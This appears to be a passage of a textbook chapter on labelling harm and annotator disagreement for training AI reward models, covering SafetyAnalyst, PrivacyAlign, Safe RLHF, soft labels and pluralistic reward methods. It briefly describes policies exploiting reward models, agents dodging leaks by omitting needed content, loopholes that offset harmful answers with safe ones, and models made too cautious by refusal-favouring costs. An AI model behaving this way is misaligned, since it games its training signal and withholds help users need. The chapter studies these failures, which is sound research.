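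*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that judges whether a model should comply with a request. The system lists everyone the response might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It then labels each effect with its likelihood, its extent and whether it is immediate. For a request to explain why businesses shouldn't hire homeless people, the list included homeless people, who might lose work, and the businesses' employees.

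The system then adds up all the effects:

$$H = \sum_{\text{people}} \; \sum_{\text{actions}} \; \sum_{\text{effects}} w_{\text{action}} \, w_{\text{likelihood}} \, w_{\text{extent}} \, w_{\text{immediacy}}$$

The system subtracts benefits when it computes its score. It uses 28 weights, which anyone can read or change. On public tests of whether a request is harmful, it reached an average F1 score of 0.81, while the existing filters scored below 0.72. Missed harms and false alarms both lower F1, which ranges from 0 to 1.

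Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 requests already marked as harmful or benign. A benefit counted for only 7.6% as much as a comparable harm, so about 13 benefits would be needed to offset one harm. Unlikely harms and minor harms counted for almost nothing. All harms above the minor level counted the same, so losing a home weighed no more than a much smaller loss. These weights are good at separating plainly dangerous requests from innocent ones, but they would be a poor guide to the landlord's letter. The formula also adds up effects, so naming more people makes the same request look worse.

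The weights don't depend on who is affected, so harm to the user and harm to a bystander count equally. A developer may want to weigh the two harms differently, since only the user chose to ask.

### Who can judge the harm

*SafetyAnalyst* used models to generate all its lists of possible effects, with 18.5 million entries for about 19,000 requests. This costs less than hiring annotators, and the lists can include people whom a hurried annotator would forget. But the entries are only guesses until someone with relevant knowledge checks them.

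Different people should fill in different columns of the record. A housing lawyer can say how often tenants miss the deadline to contest a notice. Someone who has had to leave a home in a hurry knows better than the lawyer how bad that is. Crowdworkers can reliably spot harm that is visible in the text, such as an insult or a stranger's home address. In Coyne's terms, all three groups supply evidence, but none yet has the authority to decide how much harm is acceptable.

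People from an affected group may be a small minority of the annotators. If 18 people rate a comment's offensiveness 1 out of 4 and the only two members of the group it insults rate it 4, the average is 1.3 and the comment looks mild. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) addressed this with a model that predicted each annotator's rating of a text from their demographic details and answers to a survey about online content. A second component identified the group the text targeted. The two components together estimated how members of that group would rate the text, even when few or none had. The method predicted individual ratings 22% better than the baseline and the spread among annotators 33% better.

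Predicting how members of a group would rate a text could help a developer find texts that those people should review closely. The predictions shouldn't replace their review, because they can be no better than the past ratings of a few members, and members of a group disagree with one another.

Anyone judging whether a response could harm people outside the conversation has to imagine what happens afterwards. For that reason, InstructGPT's developers dropped their question about potential harm. Text games avoid the problem because the story states what each action does. Jiminy Cricket, a 2021 collection of 25 text adventures, has labels for whether an action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how strongly on a three-point scale. MACHIAVELLI, from 2023, covers 134 interactive stories, with GPT-4 labels for deception, harm to other characters' wellbeing and the pursuit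 of power. Agents trained only to earn points in these stories tended to behave worse towards the other characters.

In a game, a developer can count the harm an agent does over a whole story instead of guessing from one reply. But the victims are fictional, and the game's author chose the consequences. An agent that avoids harming characters in a game may still draft a misleading letter for a landlord, where the harm is less obvious.

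### Labels for leaked and omitted information

Privacy is a better subject for harm labels than most because the harmful act is in the text itself. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgments of messages that AI agents write after reading a user's files, email and calendar.

In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One draft included only that information. The other added medical notes, including arm measurements showing that two children were severely malnourished. The aid worker might accept either draft, and the families would probably never learn which one the agent sent. All three annotators preferred the first draft.

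Tamber and colleagues used three open models to generate the scenarios, since collecting real ones would have violated people's privacy. They kept a scenario only if an agent leaked private information in it, and a pair of drafts only if three models all classified the pair as containing at least one leak. The leak rates below therefore describe difficult cases, not ordinary use. The private information belongs to the user in some scenarios and to a third party or several people in others.

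For each pair, annotators read the story, the user's instruction and both drafts. They marked whether each draft leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task needed. They then chose the better draft and explained why in their own words. After answering, they saw an AI-written comparison of the facts in each draft, which made no judgment about privacy, and could revise their answers.

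The dataset has 1,350 pairs, 3,516 annotations and 599 annotators. Each of the 1,150 training pairs has two to six annotators (2.5 on average), and each of the 200 test pairs has three to five (3.4 on average). Annotators agreed 78% of the time about leaks and 76% of the time about omissions. But only 16.5% of drafts got an omission mark, so annotators would often agree about omissions by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions. Annotators also couldn't see the files the agent had read, so they mostly noticed a missing fact when the other draft included it.

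Tamber and colleagues turned these labels into a reward in two ways, both based on comparing messages. The policy writes four messages for a scenario, a judge scores every pair in both orders from −2 to +2, and each message's reward is its average margin over the other three.

In one design, the judge is a frozen copy of the model being trained. Its prompt contains the two original drafts, everything the annotators wrote about them, and instructions to treat the annotations as guidance, because annotators can be wrong. When the judge compares two new emails to the logistics officer, its prompt therefore includes the annotators' objections to the medical notes.

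In the other design, a reward model learns from the annotations across all the training scenarios and then judges new messages without access to annotations. Tamber and colleagues trained it on the preferences and the leak labels but left out the omission labels, which they considered too rare to learn from.

An agent can avoid every leak by writing almost nothing, so both designs penalise very short messages. The minimum length is half the average length of the two original drafts, and a shorter message loses up to 4 points. If the drafts average 120 words, the minimum is 60, and a 30-word message loses 2 points.

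The table shows results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model. A clean message neither leaks nor omits anything. The string-matching reward comes from earlier work and checks messages against lists of required and forbidden phrases.

| Training | Leaks | Omits | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| String matching | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
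| Judge with annotations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The trained reward model cut leaks slightly further but made omissions more common, as expected, since its training had not covered omissions. The judge with annotations also led to the most clean messages from two Qwen models. Omissions still rose in both, from 41.2% to 48.8% in the larger one, so some of the extra privacy came from withholding things the user needed. For comparison, GPT-5.5 wrote clean messages 63.2% of the time without special training, or 70.7% with a prompt that stressed privacy.

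The annotations mattered. Without them, the same untrained models predicted people's preferences about as well as chance, and using one as the judge made the policy worse. Adding a few people's reasons to the prompt made it the best of the three rewards. The reasons seem to supply information that a small model lacks about what matters in a particular situation. A list of forbidden phrases can't do that. It misses paraphrases, and in 5% of the string-matching dataset's examples the same words earned both a reward and a penalty.

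Two leading models scored the results with the test annotations in view. Such annotations made judges more consistent, raising the average kappa between pairs of judges from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks. On 30 pairs labelled by the researchers, judges who saw only the annotations for the other draft reached a kappa of 0.54 with the researchers, below the 0.62 reached by a simple majority of crowdworkers. The scoring also resembles the winning reward, which may inflate that reward's results. On PrivacyLens, an outside benchmark, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but the Qwen models improved by only about 2 percentage points.

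### Putting a price on harm

Developers still have to combine separate labels for usefulness and harm into one decision. The simplest method ranks two answers by usefulness when both are safe and by harmlessness otherwise. This turns the labels back into ordinary preference pairs, and an answer marked unsafe can never rank higher because it is more useful.

Safe RLHF, which the Peking University group introduced in 2023, keeps the two judgments apart for longer. A reward model learns usefulness in the usual way, and a second model, the cost model, learns harm. Suppose annotators judge answer 1 more harmful than answer 2. If *c* is the cost model's score, and *s* is 1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe, the loss is

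$$-\log \sigma(c_1 - c_2) - \log \sigma(s_1 c_1) - \log \sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the gap between the scores. The other two push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Suppose the landlord's misleading letter is harmful and scores 2, while the accurate letter is safe and scores −1. Lowering both scores by 2.5 would leave the first term unchanged but raise the misleading letter's term from 0.13 to 0.97. Training therefore makes zero the boundary between harmful and safe scores, which it isn't in an ordinary reward model.

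The policy then has to be as useful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, usually zero. Training handles the limit by giving harm a price, λ, and maximising

$$r - \lambda c$$

where *r* is the usefulness score. When the average cost is above the limit, the price goes up, and when it is below, the price comes down. If the misleading letter has a usefulness of 8 and the accurate one has 5, the price decides between them.

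| Price of harm (λ) | Misleading letter: 8 − 2λ | Accurate letter: 5 + λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |

When the weight on harm exceeds 1, the policy's choice changes, and it gives up 3 points of usefulness to avoid 3 points of harm. A developer can see this tradeoff directly, which ordinary preference labels don't allow.

A limit on the average harm score lets the policy offset harmful answers with safe ones. If it writes the misleading letter one time in three, its average harm score is (2 − 1 − 1)/3, or zero, so it stays within the limit. Its average usefulness is 6, compared with 5 if it always writes the accurate letter. But the accurate letters to two tenants don't help the third, who is misled and moves out early. Scoring every safe answer as zero instead of −1 removes this loophole, as does setting a separate limit for each answer.

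The size of the cost score is also easy to misread as the severity of the harm. Under the loss above, a score of 2 means the model gives the answer an 88% chance of being marked harmful. A mild but obvious insult could therefore score higher than a subtle error that causes someone to lose their home. Severity labels like those in PKU-SafeRLHF can correct this only if they are included in the loss or the limit.

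Safe RLHF is often criticized for making models too cautious, which is a real risk but depends heavily on the model and the training run. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) compared it with several alternatives, including the simple safety-first rule, and used GPT-4o to rate the answers. On a Mistral model, Safe RLHF scored 8.5 for harmlessness but only 3.4 for usefulness, while the simple rule scored 6.3 and 4.9. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Safe RLHF scored higher than the simple rule for both harmlessness (8.4 against 6.5) and usefulness (5.9 against 5.6).

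Refusals need their own harm label, because a cost model trained on data that labels them only as safe will favour them. Refusing can also harm third parties, as when someone asks what to do for a friend who has taken an overdose and gets an evasive answer. PrivacyAlign's omission labels apply this idea in a limited way, and its results show the effect of a reward that ignores those labels.

### Harm without a victim to ask

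Some harms are large in total but too small for any one person to notice. Suppose a restaurant owner asks for a fake review, and 100,000 people each waste a minute because of it. The total is nearly 1,700 hours, but any single reader would call the harm trivial, and it would count for almost nothing under the fitted weights in *SafetyAnalyst*. A harm record should therefore include the number of people affected. Even with that number, an annotator who sees one answer at a time can't judge the combined effect of many fake reviews. A million of them may make all reviews useless even if no single one does measurable damage. The developer has to look at how often the model gets such requests and set a policy for the whole class.

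Somebody also has to set the limit on harm or the penalty for it. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues propose a method that adjusts a finished model's helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and they suggest letting users choose the balance. That makes sense for risks users take themselves, such as blunt language or frank medical detail, but it makes little sense for the landlord's letter, because the landlord would be choosing how much harm the tenant has to bear. Laws on eviction, privacy and defamation already set a minimum level of protection in many such cases. Above that minimum, developers mostly decide for themselves, and they have commercial reasons to side with the paying user. Publishing the limits and giving a representative panel some say over them would at least let other people object.

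Almost all existing harm labels are about third parties, who supplied hardly any of them. Reddit readers judged the disputes in Cheng and colleagues' study, crowdworkers judged the leaks in PrivacyAlign, and models labeled the effects in *SafetyAnalyst*. In the work described here, the data behind Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's method comes closest to testimony from third parties. Some of the raters belonged to the groups that the comments insulted, though they weren't necessarily the people the comments were aimed at.

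Judgments from people outside the conversation are scarce for practical reasons. A tenant who receives a landlord's letter usually doesn't know that an AI system wrote it, and a developer who contacted the tenant would reveal the landlord's private conversation. Developers could instead recruit people from both sides of real disputes, with everyone's consent, and have each side rate the same draft. They could also pay former tenants to judge letters to imaginary tenants, or give people who receive AI-written messages a way to complain. No panel can include future generations or animals, and young children can't judge a letter that moves them to another school, so developers will have to rely on other people's judgments of harm to these groups.

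Labels from third parties would also be biased toward their own interests. A tenant who wants to stay may mark every eviction letter as harmful, even an accurate and lawful one. That judgment is good evidence of how much the eviction would hurt the tenant, but it doesn't settle whether the landlord may send the letter.

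## Labels that keep disagreement between annotators

If tenants mark every eviction letter as harmful and landlords mark none, a majority vote keeps only the larger group's view. The simplest way to keep both views is a soft label, which stores the share of annotators who gave each judgment. A fuller record also stores each annotator's identity and reasons.

### What a majority vote destroys

If five landlords and five tenants compare two versions of a web page about ending a tenancy, and six of the ten prefer version A, the two groups may have voted alike or opposed each other.

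| | Landlords for A | Tenants for A | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups vote alike | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Groups oppose each other | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 10 |

A majority label records only that version A won. A soft label of 60% also shows that the vote was close, but it is the same in both rows of the table. If the groups vote alike, version A is slightly more popular in each group. If they oppose each other, version A may help landlords at the tenants' expense, and the developer may want to rewrite it.

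Only a dataset that stores each annotator's identity or group can show whether the groups vote alike or oppose each other. Knowing whether an annotator is a landlord doesn't help predict the vote if the groups vote alike, but it removes 0.61 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty in the vote if they oppose each other.

A single item is still weak evidence of a clash between groups. If six votes for A were spread at random among the ten people, five would come from one group and one from the other about 5% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs with 6–4 votes, about 48 would look like a clash by chance. A developer should therefore look for groups that differ in the same way on many items.

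### How ordinary training adds up different people

Most reward models learn from many people's comparisons without knowing who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions the annotator followed. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. For *n* possible answers, the Borda count of answer *a* is

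$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where *P* is the share of judgments that favour *a* over *b*. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

The Borda count ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 1 point and 40% prefer answer B by 10 points. Choosing A gains 0.6 points per user on average, and choosing B gains 4. But A wins the vote, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap would be the same even if the minority preferred B by 1,000 points.

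Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a few lines of reading, but some students never learn how they could afford college.

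With more than two answers, the Borda count can also contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, for a total of 1.2. Answer B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for a total of 1.4. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would win, so the result can depend on which weaker answers a dataset includes.

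This gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Few crowdworkers would think of this, but people with a stake in the model's behaviour might.

Even with hidden context, the reward model still ranks answers by their average value if the context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The ranking goes wrong when some answers matter far more to some people than to others, as with the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. Strength labels would supply the missing information, but only if one person's 10 points are worth as much as ten other people's single points. Counting strength also gives more influence to people with extreme views and to anyone who exaggerates.

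### Collecting labels that preserve disagreement

The developer first has to decide whose disagreement to record, and recruit annotators from those groups. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare how different groups of Americans judge the safety of chatbot conversations. For DICES-350, the smaller of the project's two datasets, they aimed for equal numbers of people in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age ranges and four ethnic categories. Equal groups make comparisons more precise, but they don't mirror the population, so a developer who wants to know what share of the public objects has to reweight the votes.

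How many people should judge each item depends on what the developer wants to learn. Four or five labels per item can show how common disagreement is across a dataset, but they are too few to estimate the split on any one item reliably. If a population favours A by 60 to 40, a majority of five people drawn at random picks B 32% of the time. If the population is evenly split, four annotators all agree one time in eight. A 6–4 vote is statistically compatible with 26% to 88% support, while 60 votes out of 100 narrow the range to 50–70%.

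Existing datasets make this tradeoff differently.

| Dataset | Items | People per item | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 104 | Safety, on 16 questions |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 60 to 70 | Safety, on 24 questions |
| PluriHarms | 150 requests | 100 | Harm, from 0 to 100 |
| MultiPref | 9,413 pairs | 4 | Better answer, on a five-level scale |
| HelpSteer2 | Answers to about 10,000 prompts | 3.5 on average | Five qualities, from 0 to 4 |
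| HelpSteer3-Preference | About 40,000 pairs | 3 after filtering | Better answer, on a six-level scale |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1 | Answers, from 1 to 100 |

PRISM, released in 2024, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded their backgrounds and stated values. Each person held their own conversations with the models, so the dataset covers many kinds of people but rarely has two of them judging the same answer. DICES, by contrast, has many people judging the same few conversations. A developer with a limited budget can combine the approaches by collecting one label on most items, dozens on a random sample, and extra labels on items where the early ones disagree.

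*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes listed in the table for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On average, 63% of the annotators who judged a pair in MultiPref chose the more popular answer, compared with 74% in HelpSteer2.

Some items should appear twice, to measure how often annotators agree with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. For a project that buys 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. Twenty repeats can expose someone who answers at random, but they are too few to rank careful annotators. An annotator who matches their earlier choice 80% of the time could easily score anywhere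 between 60% and 100%.

Each label should include a code identifying the annotator, relevant details of their background and a reason for the label. In DICES, annotators answer separate questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy, and a "yes" to any of them gives the reason they consider the conversation unsafe. They can also answer "unsure" instead of guessing.

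Quality checks should screen annotators for effort, not for their opinions. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 people recruited for DICES-350, including some who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label.

Finally, the developer publishes the individual votes or their distribution so others can try different ways of combining them. This can endanger annotators' privacy even without names. DICES-350 has 13 multiracial annotators, and dividing them by gender and three age ranges leaves about two people per combination. The annotators consented to having these details collected and could decline any question, but a public release may still need broader categories than the private data.

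### Training on vote shares

The Bradley-Terry loss needs only a small change to use soft labels. If a share *p* of annotators prefer answer A, and Δ is A's score minus B's, the loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(Δ), the logistic function of the score gap between two responses, equals *p*, the share of annotators who preferred the first response. The target score gap is therefore 0.41 for a 6–4 vote and 2.2 for a 9–1 vote. With majority labels, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew in both cases, so there would be no finite target.

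Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two kinds of label on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With HelpSteer3-Preference data, soft labels raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 77.7% to 79.4%. With MultiPref data, soft labels lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7%. But on a second benchmark, made up of human preferences, the MultiPref model's Brier loss improved from 0.295 to 0.236. Soft labels seem to help more reliably with estimating how close a vote will be than with predicting which answer will win.

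They also used these reward models to train small policies with PPO, and scored the policies' answers with a separate, larger reward model. The policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon began to exploit it and got worse, while the one trained with the soft-label reward model held up better. This is evidence that soft labels produced a better policy, but the scores came from another model and measured general quality, not whether the policy treated people with different views well.

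A soft label leaves two problems unsolved. A 5–5 vote may mean that nobody cares which answer wins or that two camps care a great deal, and the loss asks for a gap of zero either way. The other problem comes from the policy update. Under the RLHF objective with a drift penalty β, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by

$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If the starting model produces A and B equally often, the reward gap of 0.41 from the 6–4 vote and a β of 0.1 give odds of about 58 to 1. The trained policy produces A 98% of the time, although only 60% of annotators preferred it. It would match the vote only at a β of 1. A reward model can therefore reproduce the votes perfectly and still train a policy that rarely produces the response the minority preferred.

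### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation *s*, which measures how much people's scores vary. The chance that a random judgment favours A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

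where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve much like the logistic function. If A's mean is 1 point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the votes. If both are 2, A wins 64%. The model can thus explain a close vote by wide disagreement instead of similar quality. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators were asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The reward model received no information about which instruction applied to a pair. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% when the two were combined. A developer could use such a drop as a sign that a dataset mixes conflicting standards.

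The predicted range also helped the reward model recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. The version with fixed scores did so in 32.1% of cases when it ranked answers by their average score, but in 13.4% when it ranked them by a score near the bottom of each answer's range. With the second ranking, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. These experiments tested only reward models and did not train a policy on them.

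Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the disagreement. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so a gap of 1 between means with standard deviations of 0.5 fits the data as well as a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 1. They solve this by adding two labels to single answers, one for whether the answer clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar.

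Suppose the low bar is at 0 and the high bar at 2. If an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the low bar and a 16% chance of clearing the high one, the bars lie one standard deviation on either side of the mean, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The average opinion is the same in both cases, but people disagree more in the second.

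With HelpSteer3-Preference data, adding these labels raised accuracy on RewardBench to as much as 83.8%, compared with 79.4% for soft labels alone and 78.7% for a model that predicted means and standard deviations without them. In the PPO experiment, the policy's quality stayed high throughout training. However, the extra labels came from other reward models and AI judges, and the other methods didn't receive them, so part of the gain may come from additional information about quality rather than from modelling disagreement.

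A normal distribution has a single peak, so it cannot represent the ratings of an answer that half the annotators love and half hate. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, measured how common such splits are. In HelpSteer2, 43% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4, and 24% had both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, annotators took opposite sides on overall quality in 46% of pairs but agreed completely about harmlessness in 87%.

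One reward model uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It starts with a random number and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt and the answer, until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form one cluster or several.

On HelpSteer2, the diffusion model's predicted distributions of helpfulness ratings were on average 0.80 points from the actual ones, compared with 1.03 for a method that predicted the same overall distribution for every answer. For correctness ratings, the diffusion model also did better than that method on this measure but slightly worse on two others. It predicted separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of the answers on which annotators nearly agreed, with ratings at most one point apart.

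Wang, He and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model with each reward. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 59.4 to 74.8 with the diffusion reward, and to 71.5 and 73.6 with two ordinary reward models. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding scores were all very low, at 2.0, 1.0 and 1.3. The diffusion reward gave slightly better results, but these benchmarks measure general quality, so a higher score doesn't show that people with minority views got better answers.

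### Several reward models, or a judge that predicts votes

Halpern and colleagues represent disagreement with several reward models, each with its own consistent preferences. They call a group of models pairwise calibrated if the share of models preferring each answer in a pair matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If six of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B, three of five equally weighted models should too.

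Training begins with one reward model fitted to the vote shares. Each further model learns to correct the remaining error, and the method then readjusts the weights of all the models. A single reward model that always picks a winner has a squared error of at least 0.16 on a 6–4 vote for A, because it predicts 100% support for A when the true share is 60%. On all four datasets tested, two to four models together beat the best possible single model of this kind. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

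The study trained no policies. It compared the reward models by having them rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and their rankings diverged. The models could therefore select different answers, but this does not show that users would recognise their own views in any of them.

The reward models also don't correspond to real groups of people. Suppose two questions each split annotators evenly. The same people may have chosen the first option both times, or everyone who chose it on one question may have rejected it on the other. Both patterns produce two 50% votes, so a method that uses only vote shares cannot identify which views the same people hold. A developer would need data from tenants to justify labeling one of the models "tenants".

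An AI judge can also predict disagreement between annotators. The developer asks it what share of people would prefer response A, then trains it against individual votes with the Brier loss, as in confidence training. The developer needs enough votes from real people to train the judge, and a separate set of votes to check its calibration within each group that matters.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested AI safety models on 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people. The models predicted ratings significantly better when adapted to individual annotators, though considerable error remained. This doesn't establish that a policy trained on those predictions would behave better.

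### How much of the disagreement is noise

All these methods assume that the votes contain real differences of opinion. If people disagree because they are tired, confused or indifferent, a model that reproduces the disagreement learns their mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues found many ratings that look like noise. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, one person gave a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum harm rating of 100, then rated a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points and 71% by at most 15.

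Asking annotators the same question twice helps separate carelessness from lasting differences between people. If carelessness were the only cause of disagreement, two people would agree about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer. Suppose repeated answers match 90% of the time and answers from different people match 65% of the time. Carelessness would explain 10 points of the disagreement, and lasting differences would explain the other 25. However, the test underestimates carelessness if annotators remember their first answer. It also counts different readings of the question as lasting differences. For example, one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative while another reads it as comforting, and clearer instructions would resolve much of their disagreement.

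*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of PluriHarms requests. Such reversals should be rare if disagreement is just noise that averages out. But the paper's more detailed analysis gives different numbers. It repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a request harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent half reversed the judgment on 17 of 150 requests (11.3%), and panels of the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Together these are 18.7% of requests, so the 18.6% figure may combine them, but the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated.

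The measure of consistency is a bigger problem, because it doesn't use repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who gives a question about self-harm prevention a 10 and a request for methods a 95 therefore looks less consistent than someone who rates every self-harm request at 90, even though the first person may be judging more carefully. Such cases are likely because Li and colleagues wrote the PluriHarms requests to range from harmless to clearly harmful.

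The more consistent half of annotators also rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering for consistency therefore selects stricter people, and some judgments may have reversed because of their stricter standards rather than because noise was removed. The choice of annotators can change many labels, but this result doesn't establish which labels were right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

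Some of the disagreement is systematic. In PluriHarms, people who had experienced more abuse online tended to rate requests as more harmful, and more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. But background and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The rest isn't necessarily noise, because much of the variation comes from the requests themselves, and people with the same background can hold different values. But because these traits explain so little, a developer can't replace individual votes with a guess based on age, ethnicity and politics.

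The best use of consistency is to give an annotator's votes less weight on questions where their repeated answers show no stable view. Removing the annotator altogether also discards their reliable judgments.

### What a policy should do with a split

Even perfectly measured disagreement doesn't determine how a model should answer. Suppose the college chatbot can leave out the Pell Grant (answer A), explain it in full (B), or mention it in one sentence with a link (C). Suppose also that A is worth 1 point to the 60% of students who don't need the grant and 0 to the other 40%. B is worth 0 to the first group and 10 to the second, and C is worth 0.8 to the first and 6 to the second.

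| Rule | Answer given | Value to majority | Value to minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Highest average | B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | C | 0.8 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Random, in proportion to votes for A and B | A 60%, B 40% | 0.6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Personalised, without mistakes | A or B | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

Averaging works well when people's gains and losses are comparable and no group loses repeatedly. When one group could suffer serious harm, protecting the worst-off is safer, but it requires identifying the groups and can give a small group a veto. The calculation should also include people who are affected by the answer but had no vote, such as the tenant in the landlord's case.

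Random choice does badly in this example because more than half of the students who need the grant never hear about it, and it makes little sense for advice in general. Halpern and colleagues recommend drawing from different policies for creative work, where variety across many answers is valuable in itself.

Personalisation gives the best result in the table only because the chatbot knows who needs the grant. If it guesses a student's income from their writing, it will sometimes withhold the information from someone who needs it, and some students will object to the guess. It could ask students about their income instead. Personalisation works best for matters that affect mainly the user, such as tone or length. On political and moral questions, it can lead the chatbot to tell people what they already believe.

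Showing both views is often best when reasonable people differ and the reader can decide. But for a question of fact, such as the notice period in the landlord's letter, the model should look up the answer instead. Showing two views also takes space, and the choice of which two to show can favour one side.

An agent that acts for a user often can't present both sides of a disagreement between annotators, because it has to send one letter or make one booking. If the annotators disagreed over something the user knows, such as how much a delay would cost, the agent can ask before acting. If they disagreed over how much a landlord's letter should be allowed to harm the tenant, the developer needs to have set a rule in advance.

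## Written criticism, corrections and marks on single steps

A vote on a whole answer, even a unanimous one, doesn't show which part of the answer decided it. Suppose an assistant calculates a tenant's deposit refund in ten steps. The tenant moved out 12 days into a 30-day month and owes rent for those 12 days at $40 a day. Step 6 charges for the 18 days after the tenant left instead of the 12 days before. Every later step follows correctly from that number, and the refund comes out $240 too low.

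If a solution starts with five correct steps but then goes wrong, a checker that looks only at the final answer fails the whole solution. If other attempts pass, GRPO makes every token of the failed one less likely, including those in the five correct steps. The harm to those steps roughly cancels out over many samples, but the model is slow to learn what a reader could have pointed out once. Researchers use the term "credit assignment problem" for the difficulty of working out which parts of an answer deserve credit or blame for its result.

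| Data | What the annotator records | What the learner can infer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Another solution is better | Something here is worse | Where, and whether either refund is right |
| Step mark | Steps 1–5 are right, step 6 is wrong | The first error is in step 6 | What step 6 should have been |
| Edit | "18 days" becomes "12 days", with new sums below | The place and a correct version | Why 12 is right |
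| Comment | "Step 6 counts the days after the tenant left; charge for the days before" | The place, the reason and a rule for similar problems | The corrected sums, which the learner must work out |

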